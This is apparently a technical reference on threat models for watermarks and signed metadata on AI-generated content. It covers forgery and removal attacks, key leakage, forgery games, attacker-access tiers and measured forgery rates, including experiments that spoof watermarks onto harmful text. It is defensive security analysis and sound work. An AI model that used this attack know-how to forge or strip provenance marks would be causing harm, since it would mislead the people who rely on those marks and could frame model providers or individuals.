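# Threat models for watermarks and signatures on AI-generated content, by level of attacker access

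## Watermarks, digital signatures and the ways they can fail

Watermarks and digital signatures are two ways of showing where content came from. A watermark is a statistical signal hidden in the content's words, pixels or sound, which a detector can find with the right key. A digital signature is a string that a signer computes from a message with a secret key, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Companies that build generative AI use both. Google marks text, images, audio and video with a family of watermarks called SynthID. Anthropic has announced that its Claude models released after 2 August 2026 carry a version of SynthID-Text, the family's text watermark. Desyatirikov (2026) used this announcement as the starting point for an audit in *Watermark Claims Under Test*.

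In the thirteenth century, paper mills worked wire patterns into their moulds to identify the maker, and by the eighteenth century watermarks helped to protect banknotes. Present demand comes partly from Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI output in a machine-readable format. It also comes from the weakness of the obvious alternative, guessing from style. *SoK* (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, found that the error rates of such guessing typically stay above one in a thousand, and that OpenAI had withdrawn its own classifier because it was inaccurate.

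### Digital signatures and signed metadata

A signature scheme consists of three procedures. Key generation produces a random private key and a matching public key. Signing takes a message and the private key and returns a signature. In practice, the signer first runs the message through a hash function, which condenses a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and then signs the fingerprint. Verification takes the message, the signature and the public key and returns whether the signature is valid. If a single bit of the message changes, the fingerprint changes too, and the old signature is no longer valid. The signer can publish the public key because nobody can feasibly derive the private key from it.

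A digital signature lets the recipient detect unauthorized changes to data and authenticate the signer's identity, according to *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard*, which Dang, Lichtinger and colleagues wrote for the US standards institute NIST.

All of this depends on the underlying mathematical problems staying hard, and that assumption has recently become less certain. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but they said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which include the standard by Dang and colleagues. Writers of security analyses should therefore name the signature algorithm they use, because "a standard digital signature" is no longer quite specific enough.

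Signatures usually accompany content as signed metadata, a digitally signed record of origin attached to the file. The main standard for it comes from C2PA, a coalition of media and technology companies. Software or a camera records where the file came from, what edits it has had and whether AI was involved. It adds a hash of the content and signs the whole record with its private key, which the signer must keep safe for the scheme to work. A reader's application later recomputes the hash, checks the signature with the public key and looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers.

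C2PA acknowledges that a valid record shows only that the file and its history are unaltered since signing, not that the content is true. Anyone can remove the record, so the coalition suggests adding a watermark, which stays in the pixels and can lead back to a stored copy of the record. Support for post-quantum signatures is still only planned, so the December disclosure is relevant to the standard, though nobody has said publicly whether the weaknesses affect the algorithms it uses now.

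### Watermarks and their keys

A generative model usually has several acceptable ways to continue, and it chooses among them at random. *Detecting AI fingerprints* (Srinivasan, 2024) compares a statistical watermark to loading the dice for that choice. The best-known scheme for text comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). Before each word, a keyed procedure uses the preceding word to split the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The scheme then makes the model slightly more likely to choose green words. Readers don't notice the change, but over a few hundred words it produces a clear excess of green words.

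The push toward words on one list works only where several next words are plausible. After "Barack", the next word is almost certainly "Obama", whichever list it is on. It is therefore easy to embed a watermark in a children's story, harder in computer code, and impossible in a recitation of the Declaration of Independence.

*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) describes a watermark much like a signature scheme, with one procedure to generate the keys, another to apply the mark and a third to check for it. Applying a valid mark requires the private key, and detecting one requires the verification key. If the verification key is public, anyone can check content themselves. Unlike the public key of a signature scheme, however, it may have to stay secret, in which case the provider runs the detector and everyone else must submit their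 content and trust the answer.

In many watermarks, the key used to detect the mark is also the key used to write it. Anyone who can recompute the green lists to count green words can also write with them. Kirchenbauer and colleagues allowed for either a public detector or a private one behind an interface. Zhao and colleagues point out that publishing the key does no harm if the mark only has to preserve quality and avoid accidental errors. Publishing it does a great deal of harm if the mark is meant as proof of origin, unless the scheme separates checking from marking, as a digital signature does.

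### Detecting a text watermark: a worked example

Take a text of 200 words (strictly tokens, which are words or fragments of words), and suppose that half the vocabulary is green at every step. A writer who knows nothing of the key will hit a green word about half the time, so the expected count is 100. The detector finds 135. To judge how odd that is, it computes a z-score, the distance from the expected count measured in standard deviations:

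z = (matches − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of words and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. The standard deviation is √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7.07 words. The surplus of 35 words is therefore 35 / 7.07 = 4.95 standard deviations. By the normal approximation, chance alone would produce a surplus that large about four times in ten million.

The provider still has to choose a detection threshold. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used z above 4, which in a 200-word text means at least 129 matches. The false positive rate, the probability that the detector flags content with no connection to the key, is then about 3 in 100,000. In their test on texts of this length, the detector caught 98.4% of the watermarked texts, which averaged 159.5 matches. The texts it missed were mostly ones where the model had little choice of words, often passages it had memorized.

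Whether a false-positive rate is low enough depends on how many texts the detector checks. A platform that checks ten million human-written posts would wrongly flag about 300 at a rate of 0.003% and 100,000 at 1%. Srinivasan considers even 1% too high for many uses, including spam filtering and education.

The survey by Zhao and colleagues defines the false-positive guarantee for any fixed text, with the probability taken over the random choice of key. The guarantee therefore covers every kind of writer, including people working in a second language. Real detectors can fall short of it. If the key happens to make "Obama" green after "Barack", a human article that repeats the name forty times collects forty matches from a single random choice. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase once. Lin and colleagues describe a slower problem. As watermarked text spreads,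 honest people read it, rework it and absorb its phrasing, so their own writing is no longer entirely independent of the key.

### Removal, forgery and loss of the key

The cases discussed so far don't involve an attacker. Zhao and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goal, which matters because different goals harm different people.

Removal means altering marked content so that the check fails. It harms anyone who relies on the mark to notice machine-made content, such as a teacher reading essays, a platform looking for tailored scams, or an AI developer trying to keep synthetic text out of its training data. Signed metadata takes no skill to remove, since deleting the record is enough.

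Forgery means getting content to pass the check although the legitimate signer never produced it. The first victim is the signer. Lin and colleagues give the example of someone who puts a model owner's watermark on harmful content to frame the owner. Forgery can also harm bystanders, such as someone whose genuine essay an enemy passes off as a chatbot's work. In 2024 Srinivasan considered removal the more typical attack and called the importance of forgery speculative, but said it would grow if people began using marks to determine which model had produced something, for example to assign liability. Lin and colleagues have this kind of accountability in mind as one of the main uses.

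A leaked key does more damage than forgery or removal alone. An attacker who has a watermark's private key can usually forge and remove the watermark at will, and once the leak is known, every item marked under that key becomes doubtful evidence, including the genuine ones. Zhao and colleagues judge extracting the key to be much harder than forgery or removal, but they add that neither attack requires it.

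A forger who knows only part of the marking rule can still forge the watermark. In the 200-word example, suppose the forger knows which words are green at 70 positions and chooses the other 130 words without knowing. On average, half of those 130 will be green by chance, so the expected count is 70 + 65 = 135, the same score as before. An analysis that considers only whether the key can leak therefore misses much of the risk.

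A low false positive rate does not protect against deliberate forgery. The figure of 3 in 100,000 applies only to text written without reference to the key. A forger's text depends on the key, whether through marked samples, the detector's answers or the verification key itself, so the coin-toss calculation does not apply to it. Even if a provider published its watermark key, the false positive rate, as defined, would not change.

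Lin and colleagues note that existing guarantees against removal typically allow the attacker to request marked text and use the detector, while the usual guarantee against false positives, which cryptographers call soundness, allows neither. Unforgeability therefore needs its own definition and its own evidence. It means that no feasible attacker without the private key can produce a forgery, and cryptographers state it as a game between attacker and signer.

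### Why a mark that survives editing is easier to misuse

Providers want robustness, meaning that the detector still finds the mark after someone alters the content. People trim and paraphrase text, and websites compress images. To show how much alteration their mark could withstand, Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered a text of 1,000 words, all green, and an attacker who knows the rule and changes 200 of them in the most damaging way. Each change can spoil two matches, which leaves 600 green words and a z-score of about 6.3, still well above the detection threshold.

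They presented this as a strength, and it is one against removal. But 200 words also gives plenty of room to someone who wants to keep the mark and change the message, since reversing the meaning of a text may take only a few words.

*Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper by designers of a defence, shows how a watermarked passage praising a prizewinner can be turned into an attack on them. In the original, 95% of the words are green. In the altered version, the "problem-solver" has become a "troublemaker", notorious for questionable character, but 85% of the words are still green and the detector still accepts the text as watermarked. The attacker needs one piece of genuinely watermarked content, but no key or access to the detector. The paper gives no success rate for this single example, but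 the reason it works is general. The detector scores each word against the words just before it, so changing "good" to "bad" at the end of a sentence affects that word's score and leaves all earlier scores unchanged.

The conflict between robustness and unforgeability extends beyond one scheme. If a forgery is any text that the detector accepts but the model did not produce word for word, then every lightly edited text that a robust detector accepts is a forgery. Zhao and colleagues call the two properties fundamentally incompatible under this definition.

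A digital signature, at the other extreme, becomes invalid if even one bit of the content changes. This prevents anyone from turning praise into abuse while keeping the signature valid, but correcting a comma or saving a picture in another format also invalidates it. Hiding the signature inside the text does not solve this problem. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) presents an unforgeable watermark of this kind that tolerates no change in the signed block of text, and attributes this to the "inherent fragility of digital signatures".

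There are ways to reduce the conflict, but each has drawbacks. Zhao and colleagues propose running two separate checks on the same marked content, a tolerant one to detect AI output in general and an exact one before anyone attributes the content to a particular model. This works in theory, but it relies on people not treating a positive result from the tolerant check as proof of authorship. Liu and colleagues trained a model to choose the green words according to the meaning of the whole text, so that a paraphrase keeps the mark and a reversal of sentiment destroys it. They report good results on two benchmarks, but those results may not hold for kinds of edits they didn't test.

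Lin and colleagues redefine forgery so that only text far from everything the model produced counts. Their construction measures distance by how many symbols differ, so replacing "problem-solver" with "troublemaker" is a small change. They concede that no single measure of closeness is likely to settle every question of blame, so their detector can also recover the part of the original text that the suspect passage came from, letting a person see which words the model wrote.

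## How to state what an attacker has access to

A claim that nobody can feasibly forge a mark applies only to a particular attacker, and a threat model is the written description of that attacker. It specifies the attacker's goal, access and budget, what stays secret, and what counts as success. Cryptographers worked out most of this vocabulary for digital signatures in the 1980s. Watermarking researchers have since borrowed from it, though often only in part.

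### The attack ladder for digital signatures

Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988) complained in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* that people called signature schemes "secure" without specifying the kind of attack, so it was no surprise when an unforeseen attack later broke one. They ranked attacks by how the attacker obtains signatures.

In a key-only attack, the attacker has only the public key. In a known-message attack, the attacker also has valid signatures on messages that somebody else chose. In a chosen-message attack, the attacker picks the messages and the signer signs them. Chosen-message attacks come in three strengths. In a generic attack, the attacker fixes the whole list of messages before seeing the public key, so the same list works against any signer. In a directed attack, the attacker sees the public key before fixing the list.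 In an adaptive attack, the most severe, the attacker chooses each new message after studying all the earlier signatures.

Goldwasser and colleagues justify the adaptive attack with the example of a notary public, who has to sign more or less any document on demand. A company that marks every output of a public model is in a similar position, except that a chatbot's user supplies only a prompt, while a notary's client brings the finished document. Generation access therefore gives a watermark forger less control over what gets marked than a signature forger has in the adaptive attack. The size of the difference depends on how literally the model follows instructions.

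A scheme can be strong against one kind of attack and useless against another. In a signature scheme by Michael Rabin, forging a signature on a given message is as hard as factoring a large number, as long as the attacker sees only signatures on messages that others chose. If the attacker can choose the messages to be signed, they can recover the private key. The claim that forgery is as hard as factoring would therefore mislead a notary, who signs documents that other people choose, unless it came with the kind of access it assumes.

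Goldwasser and colleagues also ranked attacks by what the enemy achieves. The worst outcome is a total break, in which the enemy computes the private key. In a universal forgery, the enemy finds a signing procedure that works as well as the signer's own, possibly without the same key. In a selective forgery, the enemy signs a particular message chosen in advance. In an existential forgery, the enemy produces a valid signature on at least one message but has no control over the message, which may be nonsense.

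An existential forgery may be only a minor nuisance, but ruling it out is the strongest promise a designer can make, because it rules out the other grades too. The standard goal for signatures is therefore to prevent even existential forgery, the easiest kind, under an adaptive chosen-message attack, which gives the attacker the most access. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their scheme meets this goal if factoring is hard. An attack, by contrast, is more alarming when it achieves a more serious forgery with less access. With watermarks, the grade of forgery also affects who is harmed. Gibberish that passes the check doesn't incriminate anyone, but a selective forgery can put a provider's mark on a specific libel.

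### What stays secret

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Cayre, Fontaine and Furon applied this principle to watermarks in *Watermarking security part I* (2005). They reasoned that designers shouldn't count on an undisclosed algorithm for protection because nobody can measure how much it gives. Designers may still keep the algorithm secret, but whoever assesses the scheme should play the part of a pirate who has obtained it.

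*PURA* (2026), a design for text watermarks, follows this rule by defining two attackers. The weaker one makes generic edits that ignore how the watermark works. The stronger one has the full public specification, open-source language models and collections of watermarked text, and can run copies of the scheme built from the specification. Neither has the secret key or gets any feedback from the detector.

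The principle that the attacker knows "everything except the key" is harder to apply when the secret isn't a short string. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's image watermark, in which one trained neural network (the encoder) adds the mark to a finished picture and another (the decoder) looks for it. If anyone who holds the encoder can mark pictures with it, its weights work as a private key, and the principle leaves unclear whether the attacker has them. A text watermark that applies a random key on top of a language model doesn't have this problem, since the model's weights reveal nothing about a key drawn separately. Gowal and colleagues note that if the encoder or decoder becomes public, payloads (the hidden messages that marks carry) derived from private keys become more important.

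A threat model should list its secrets one by one. *LoRo-Mark* (2026), a watermark for the behaviour of AI agents, does this well. In its unforgeability statement, the forger knows the detection and embedding keys but not the private key, and has never seen a genuine marked sequence for the situations under attack. Someone checking a deployment can ask who holds each item on that list.

### Watermark attacks by what the attacker observes

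Cayre and colleagues also carried over the idea of grading attackers by what they see. In a watermarked-only attack, the attacker has some number of marked items. In a known-message attack, the attacker also knows the message hidden in each item, such as an author's name. This term is also used for signatures, but here "message" means the payload. In a known-original attack, the attacker also has the unmarked original of each item.

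That last attacker already has the unmarked originals and wants to learn about the key, then use that knowledge on other content marked under it. The paper gives the example of films on DVD, which studios mark for copy protection although unprotected versions of old films are already in circulation. It leaves other cases for later study, including an attacker who has only poorer copies of the originals, such as thumbnails or trailers.

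In the 2005 list, an attacker who knows the name hidden in a film and an attacker who has the unmarked film are both stronger than one who has only watermarked films. Neither of the two is stronger than the other, because neither the name nor the unmarked film reveals the other.

Cayre and colleagues measured security as the number of observations an attacker needs to estimate the key. For a key K and observations O₁ to O_N, the remaining uncertainty is:

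H(K | O₁…O_N) = H(K) − I(K; O₁…O_N)

H(K) is the attacker's initial uncertainty about the key, in bits, and I is the information about the key that the observations have leaked. Suppose the key has 128 random bits and each marked picture leaks two new bits. After 64 pictures the uncertainty is zero, and only one key fits what the attacker has seen. For keys made of continuous quantities, the paper uses another measure, under which the smallest achievable squared error falls in inverse proportion to the number of independent samples. Four times as many samples can halve the typical error, and even a small number of samples reveals something about the key.

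The measure considers only information and ignores computing effort. The public key of an ordinary signature scheme typically contains enough information to fully determine the private key, but nobody can feasibly compute it. A low security level therefore indicates a possible weakness, which an attacker may not be able to exploit in practice.

A forger may not need the exact key. *Key Length Estimation of Zero-Bit Watermarking Schemes*, by Bas and Furon, defines effective key length by the probability of guessing any key that works as well as the real one. If that probability is one in a million, the effective key length is about 20 bits, however long the actual key is. Bas and Furon found that security in this sense doesn't conflict with robustness for the two schemes they studied. There is still a trade-off between robustness and unforgeability, because a forger can edit a genuinely marked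 text without guessing any key.

### The forgery game

Cryptographers put access and success together in a game. A referee generates the keys and gives the attacker whatever the threat model allows. The attacker makes requests and finally hands over one item, x\*. The scheme is unforgeable if, for every feasible attacker A:

Pr[ Verify(vk, x\*) = true and x\* ∉ Q ] ≤ negl(λ), where x\* ← A^(Mark(sk, ·), Verify(vk, ·))

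Here sk is the private key, vk is the verification key and Q is the list of all responses the attacker received from the marking algorithm. The attacker may query the two procedures in the exponent, and the dots show where the attacker's inputs go. The parameter λ mostly stands for the length of the keys. "Feasible" means the running time grows no faster than some power of λ, and negl(λ) is a probability that shrinks faster than one divided by any power of λ.

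Changing the attacker's access changes the list of oracles in the exponent. Removing Verify leaves the attacker without a detector. Replacing Mark with a fixed set of signed samples turns the game into a known-message attack. Zhao and colleagues give the attacker the key for the exact attribution check, which is more access than answering queries would provide, because an attacker with the key can run any number of checks in private.

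Some definitions give the attacker far less access than they seem to. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines unforgeability for an attacker whose only inputs are an image and the security parameter. A scheme could satisfy this definition as written and still fail as soon as the attacker saw one watermarked image. All seven forgery attacks in the survey's summary table assume that the attacker has watermarked images.

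The condition x\* ∉ Q excludes replay. Goldwasser and colleagues observe that passing around an authentic handwritten signature isn't forgery, and neither is obtaining a signature on the target message from the real signer. A genuine marked picture can still mislead people if its caption is false, but the mark correctly identifies where the picture came from.

In the game, Q is complete because the attacker can get marked content only by asking for it. In a deployed system, marked content from millions of other users is also available, and a verbatim copy of someone else's output would pass the check without being on the attacker's own list. Q must therefore include everything the signer ever marked, so a tester needs either the provider's records or test content that the model plainly never produced. Variants for marks that should survive editing, including the one by Lin and colleagues,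 require x\* to be far from everything in Q, not just different from it.

The formula also lacks the numbers needed to judge a real system. *LoRo-Mark* bounds the chance of success in a single attempt by 2⁻ⁿ, where n is a length set in the scheme, plus small terms for the underlying cryptography. Leaving those terms aside, if n were 32, one attempt would succeed about once in 4.3 billion. A million attempts fixed in advance could raise the chance to about one in 4,300, and the single-attempt bound doesn't cover an attacker who learns from the result of each try. Cayre and colleagues cite figures for how many queries it takes to learn a key from a detector's answers. One classical scheme takes about N and the asymmetric schemes then known take about N², where N is the length of the signal. For a signal of length 1,000, those are about a thousand and a million queries.

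A paper should report the detection threshold with any success rate. In the earlier 200-word example, a forger who guesses the other words must know the green words at 58 positions to average 129 matches, the detection threshold. If the provider accepts a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold drops to about 117 matches and 34 positions are enough. Successful forgery at the looser threshold doesn't show that the attack works at the stricter one.

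### Published gradings compared

Four published frameworks try to list what an attacker of AI watermarks might have access to. Zhao and colleagues ask nine questions, which Cao and colleagues adapt into eight capabilities for images. Gowal and colleagues describe threats to a system that had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) defines five tiers for use in courts and military decisions.

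| What the attacker may hold | Zhao and colleagues | Cao and colleagues | Gowal and colleagues | Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked content | Yes, with the number | Yes | As part of pairs | No separate tier |
| New output on request | Yes | Not separate from marked content | Access through an interface | Implied in tier 1 |
| Matched pairs, marked and unmarked | No | No | Yes | No |
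| Detector answers | Yes, with number and detail | Yes, plain or detailed | Yes, with query limits | No |
| Surrogate model | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a tool | Tier 3 |
| Model weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keys | Marking under chosen keys | Marking under chosen keys | Access to secrets | Signing key, tier 5 |
| Computing power or money | No | No | Yes | Tier 5 only |

The nine questions by Zhao and colleagues make the best starting checklist because they cover the attacker's access without ranking it. Can the attacker obtain new output marked under the same key? If not, how many marked and unmarked items does the attacker have? Can the attacker query the model with the watermark switched off? How often does the verifier answer, and does it return a yes-or-no verdict or a probability? The list has no question about the attacker's computing power or about whether the marked and unmarked items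 match.

Cao and colleagues sort attacker capabilities into access to data and access to systems. Their list omits a useful distinction between attackers who collect marked pictures and those who request them. It also counts knowledge of the embedding method as a special capability, which is odd because their survey loosely adopts Kerckhoffs's principle. Of the seven forgery attacks in their table, five use a surrogate model, three use unmarked pictures, and none queries the detector, so a provider that only restricts access to its detector prevents none of them.

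*SynthID-Image* starts its framework with the attacker's objectives, which include removal, forgery, stealing the watermarking model, extracting secrets and tampering with the payload. It then covers access, secrets, matched pairs and resources. The threat-model section lists what to specify but gives no figures for query limits or computing power.

Gowal and colleagues derive an attacker's access from how a company deploys its watermarking system. A company that runs the encoder and decoder internally controls access to pairs of unmarked and marked content, to queries and to secrets, although it may open detection to partners or the public. If it sells marking as a service, its customers have pairs and possibly secrets. If it publishes the models, pairs become widely available. Gowal and colleagues consider removal a less relevant threat for open models, because it is so easy, and forgery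 a more important one. They also warn that an open model can help attackers build surrogates for a similar internal one. A threat model for one product should therefore account for what the company has released elsewhere.

Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva define five tiers: (1) regenerating an item with the same model and prompt, (2) ordinary processing such as compression and cropping, (3) regenerating it with a different model, (4) running published removal attacks, and (5) forging signed metadata with a compromised signing key. Some of the definitions are usefully specific. Tier 2 specifies JPEG quality 75 and a crop of 10% from each side, and tier 5 sets a budget of less than $50,000.

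However, its scale of "increasing capability" mixes what an attacker does to the content (tiers 1 to 4) with what an attacker has (tier 5). Stealing a signing key for C2PA metadata doesn't help someone remove a watermark, so reaching tier 5 doesn't bring the abilities of tier 4. No tier covers forging a watermark from signed samples, and none mentions the detector. A scheme could therefore do well on all five tiers without being tested against the kind of forgery in Cao and colleagues' table.

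### What "black-box" leaves out

Many papers summarise an attacker's access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but they use these labels differently. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026), the labels describe only access to the detector. A black-box attacker gets a yes or no from a public detector, a grey-box attacker gets a p-value (the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high), and a white-box attacker gets a score for every token. Gowal and colleagues use "black-box" for anyone who reaches the system through its interface and doesn't have the weights. Cao and colleagues describe an attack that averages over many pictures as grey-box if the marked and unmarked pictures match and black-box if they don't, and neither version involves a detector. In *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026), "black-box" describes the watermarking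 scheme's access instead of an attacker's, and means that the scheme can run the generator without seeing inside it.

"No-box" means different things in different papers. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* uses it to mean that there is no public detector. In *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (2026), the no-box attacker sees only the released text, has no collection of marked texts and can't query the detector or the generator, but may run their own models. The same paper includes a "detector-access" test in which the attacker receives the provider's secret key, though most readers would take the term to mean that the attacker can only submit text to the detector, for example through a web form.

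Suppose two laboratories each report that a watermark resists black-box forgery. One gave its attacker 10,000 yes-or-no answers from the detector but no watermarked pictures, while the other provided 5,000 watermarked pictures but no access to the detector. Published papers use "black-box" in both senses. An ordinary subscriber who can generate pictures and check them has both kinds of access, and neither report covers what such a subscriber could do.

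### The levels used in this reference

The levels below describe how the attacker obtains signed content, code or keys. At every level, we follow Kerckhoffs's principle and assume that the attacker knows how the scheme works.

| Level | What the attacker holds |
|---|---|
| Public information only | The published description of the scheme |
| Signed samples | A stated number of signed samples that the attacker did not choose |
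| Metered generation access | New signed samples on request, up to a stated limit |
| Unlimited generation access | As many signed samples as the attacker's own time and money allow |
| Source code and model weights | The software and weights, but not the private key |
| Private key or use of the signer | The key itself, or a way to make the signer sign the attacker's content |

Besides the access level, a threat model should also state what access the attacker has to the detector, whether the attacker has a surrogate model and what kind, and whether the attacker has matched pairs of marked and unmarked content. Detector access can be none, a yes-or-no answer, a score, or the verification key itself, and should be listed with the number of queries.

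Only some of the access levels in the table can be ranked. Unlimited generation includes everything metered generation offers, and metered generation can supply signed samples, provided they are all marked with the same key. Access to source code or weights can't be ranked against these. Someone who downloads a model's weights can generate as much unmarked text as they like but, without the private key, may not be able to produce one signed sample. The unforgeability guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who has the private key, so security then depends on how well the signer protects it.

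An attacker's access to the detector can vary independently of their access to the generator. Gowal and colleagues say that trusted testers can use the SynthID verification service. A tester might be able to check pictures but not generate them, while a subscriber might generate thousands of pictures without ever seeing the detector's verdict. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) includes a security game in which the attacker has a restricted detection key but no access to the marking algorithm. In the removal game in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026), the attacker sees marked samples, unmarked samples and the detector's answers together.

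Anyone can download an open model to use as a surrogate, whether or not they have an account with the provider. Access to matched pairs, the marked and unmarked versions of the same content, depends on how the provider adds the mark. A customer who sends a finished picture to a marking service gets a new pair each time, but a chatbot subscriber never sees the unmarked version of an answer, so even unlimited generation access may not yield any pairs.

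The budget should cover the life of the key. Over two years, a limit of 1,000 requests a day allows 730,000 signed samples from one account, and more if the attacker opens several accounts. Gowal and colleagues point out that a company can update its decoder at any time but must keep recognizing content that old encoders marked. Samples that an attacker collected years ago may therefore still be useful.

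### A threat model written out

*Reject and Report* (2026), a watermark for AI-generated images that is meant to expose forgeries, comes with a threat model clear enough to restate entry by entry:

- Goal: to make the verifier attribute an image to a model that did not produce it. The image may be new content of the forger's choice or an existing clean picture that has to look unchanged.
- Access: marked images from the service, generated from the forger's own prompts. The forger cannot query the verifier.
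- Budget: one marked image is enough for the forgeries considered.
- Secrets: the two items that the detector needs to run, which only the verifier holds.
- Success: the verdict "Watermarked". The other possible verdicts, "Unwatermarked", "Unverified" and "Forged", all count as failures for the forger.

In this report's terms, this is metered generation access with a limit of one and no detector access. An analyst who reuses it should also record a surrogate model, which Cao and colleagues list for both kinds of forgery, and a limit on computing power. For honest users, the designers also require that the verifier rarely label a natural or merely compressed image "Forged" and that the scheme produce no more false positives than its underlying watermark. Without such conditions, a detector that rejected everything would count as perfectly unforgeable. If the provider later opened its verifier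 to the public, the access entry would be wrong and any result that depended on it would need retesting, even if the watermark and its keys had not changed.

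## What can be learned from signed samples, from a few to unlimited generation

Collecting a million valid digital signatures from one signer barely helps an attacker forge another. Each signature depends on the hash of one particular message, and a sound scheme leaves no feasible way to use existing signatures to sign a new message. This holds even if the attacker chose all the messages, as in the adaptive attack that Goldwasser and colleagues described. A company that signs its output therefore doesn't need to limit how much it releases to prevent forgery.

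Most watermarks leak information because a detector must recognize new texts, which it does by checking them against a rule that the provider applies to every text it marks. Each marked text is therefore another observation of the same rule, and an attacker can accumulate these observations as long as the provider keeps the same key.

Suppose a watermark has one fixed green list covering half the vocabulary, and it makes green words 1.5 times as common as in ordinary writing and red words half as common. A word that people normally use once in a thousand words will probably not appear in a single marked text of 200 words. In 200 such texts, or 40,000 words, ordinary writing would contain it about 40 times, give or take 6. The marked texts will contain it about 60 times if it is green and 20 times if it is red, so an attacker can tell which it is without the key.

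A rule that depends on context leaves less evidence about each list. If the preceding word selects the list, the 40,000 words are divided among thousands of lists instead of one. If several preceding words select it, most combinations appear once or never. A forger can still succeed with incomplete knowledge, since knowing the green words at 70 positions was enough in the earlier 200-word example.

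Some watermarks have a proof that no feasible number of requests helps a forger, as Lin and colleagues' definition requires. The experiments on learning from samples mostly concern watermarks without such a proof.

### Forgery rates at 10, 100 and 10,000 samples

*Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Multi-Key Watermarking* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) measures how forgers improve as they collect more samples. The provider in the experiment runs Mistral-7B, a small open model, and marks its output with KGW-SelfHash, a variant of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' green-list watermark. In this variant, a word's colour depends on the word itself and the words just before it. A quarter of the vocabulary is green, and the bias toward green words is a strong 4, where many experiments use 2.

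Both attackers know the watermarking method and its settings but not the key, and neither can query the detector. One uses the provider's own model, which anyone can download. The other has only Gemma-2B, a smaller surrogate model. Each learns to imitate the watermark from a fixed number of the provider's responses, which run to 800 tokens.

The attackers have to put the mark on text that the provider's model would refuse to write. The test requests come from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful prompts. The success rate is the share of all attempts in which the detector accepts the text, at a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, and language models acting as judges rate it as harmful.

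| Signed samples collected | Attacker with the provider's model | Attacker with a smaller surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | At most 9% | At most 9% |
| 100 | 9% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 63% |

Success rates hardly change between 10 and 100 samples, which suggests that successes in this range have little to do with what the attackers learned. The rates start to improve noticeably only above 500 samples.

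When the forged text doesn't have to be harmful, both attackers' success rates rise as high as 100% at 10,000 samples. So the 21% and 37% of harmful forgeries that failed did so because the attackers' own models often didn't write anything harmful enough, not because the watermark stopped them. In one failed attempt that Aremu and colleagues print, the detector score is far above the threshold, but the text is a lecture on why violence is serious. A forger who wants to attribute a dull, false statement to a provider doesn't have that problem, so the relevant figure is the one near 100%.

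The experiments also needed only modest computing power and ran on a single graphics card. Generating 10,000 samples took about 80 hours, and training a forger on them took little more than an hour.

Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, had already shown that an attacker with generation access could forge and remove leading text watermarks for under $50, with an average success rate above 80%. Attacks published in 2026 needed fewer samples. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) used 2,000 marked texts to match what the earlier method achieved with 10,000. *RLSpoofer* reached 62% against one watermark after training on 100 pairs of human text and marked paraphrase, while older methods reached 6% with up to 10,000 samples. Providers therefore can't rely on the sample count from a published attack as a safe limit, because a later attack may need fewer.

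### How much a sample reveals depends on the watermark

The watermark's design can matter more than the number of samples. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (Carmona, Irureta and colleagues, 2026) compared nine text watermarks, including their own KeyedLex, against forgers who know the design but have neither the key nor the detector. The forgers learned from 200 marked texts in one version of the test and from 5,000 to 12,000 in the stronger versions. Carmona and colleagues measured how often the detector accepted the best forger's texts, at a 5% false positive rate, and how much the most damaging edit reduced the detector's ability to recognize marked text. The table gives results for seven of the nine watermarks on two small models, OPT-1.3B and Mistral-7B.

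| Watermark | What selects the favoured words | Forgeries accepted | Signal lost to editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | Nothing, the list never changes | 100% / 100% | 15% / 18% |
| KGW-1 | The previous word | 94% / 90% | 37% / 41% |
| SIR | The meaning of the text so far | 87% / 94% | 25% / 22% |
| KeyedLex | The grammar of the previous sentence | 33% / 56% | 53% / 60% |
| DiPmark | Several previous words | 9% / 8% | 91% / 92% |
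| SynthID | Several previous words | 6% / 9% | 66% / 68% |
| KGW-4 | Several previous words | 5% / 7% | 93% / 80% |

Unmarked text passes 5% of the time at this threshold, so the forgers learned almost nothing about the three watermarks at the bottom of the table. Those three are also the easiest to remove. When several preceding words select the list, the same combination rarely recurs, which makes the list hard for a forger to learn, but changing any one of those words destroys the match. KeyedLex falls between the extremes in both columns. Its list changes only once per sentence, and its detector tries every list instead of working out which one applied.

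Carmona and colleagues go too far in concluding that the kind of watermark now in use at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI "cannot be forged". They tested SynthID as Google released it, because the versions that Anthropic and OpenAI use are not public. They tested KGW-4 only against the forger with 200 texts. KGW-SelfHash, which the attackers in a study by Aremu and colleagues forged 79% of the time, also depends on several preceding words.

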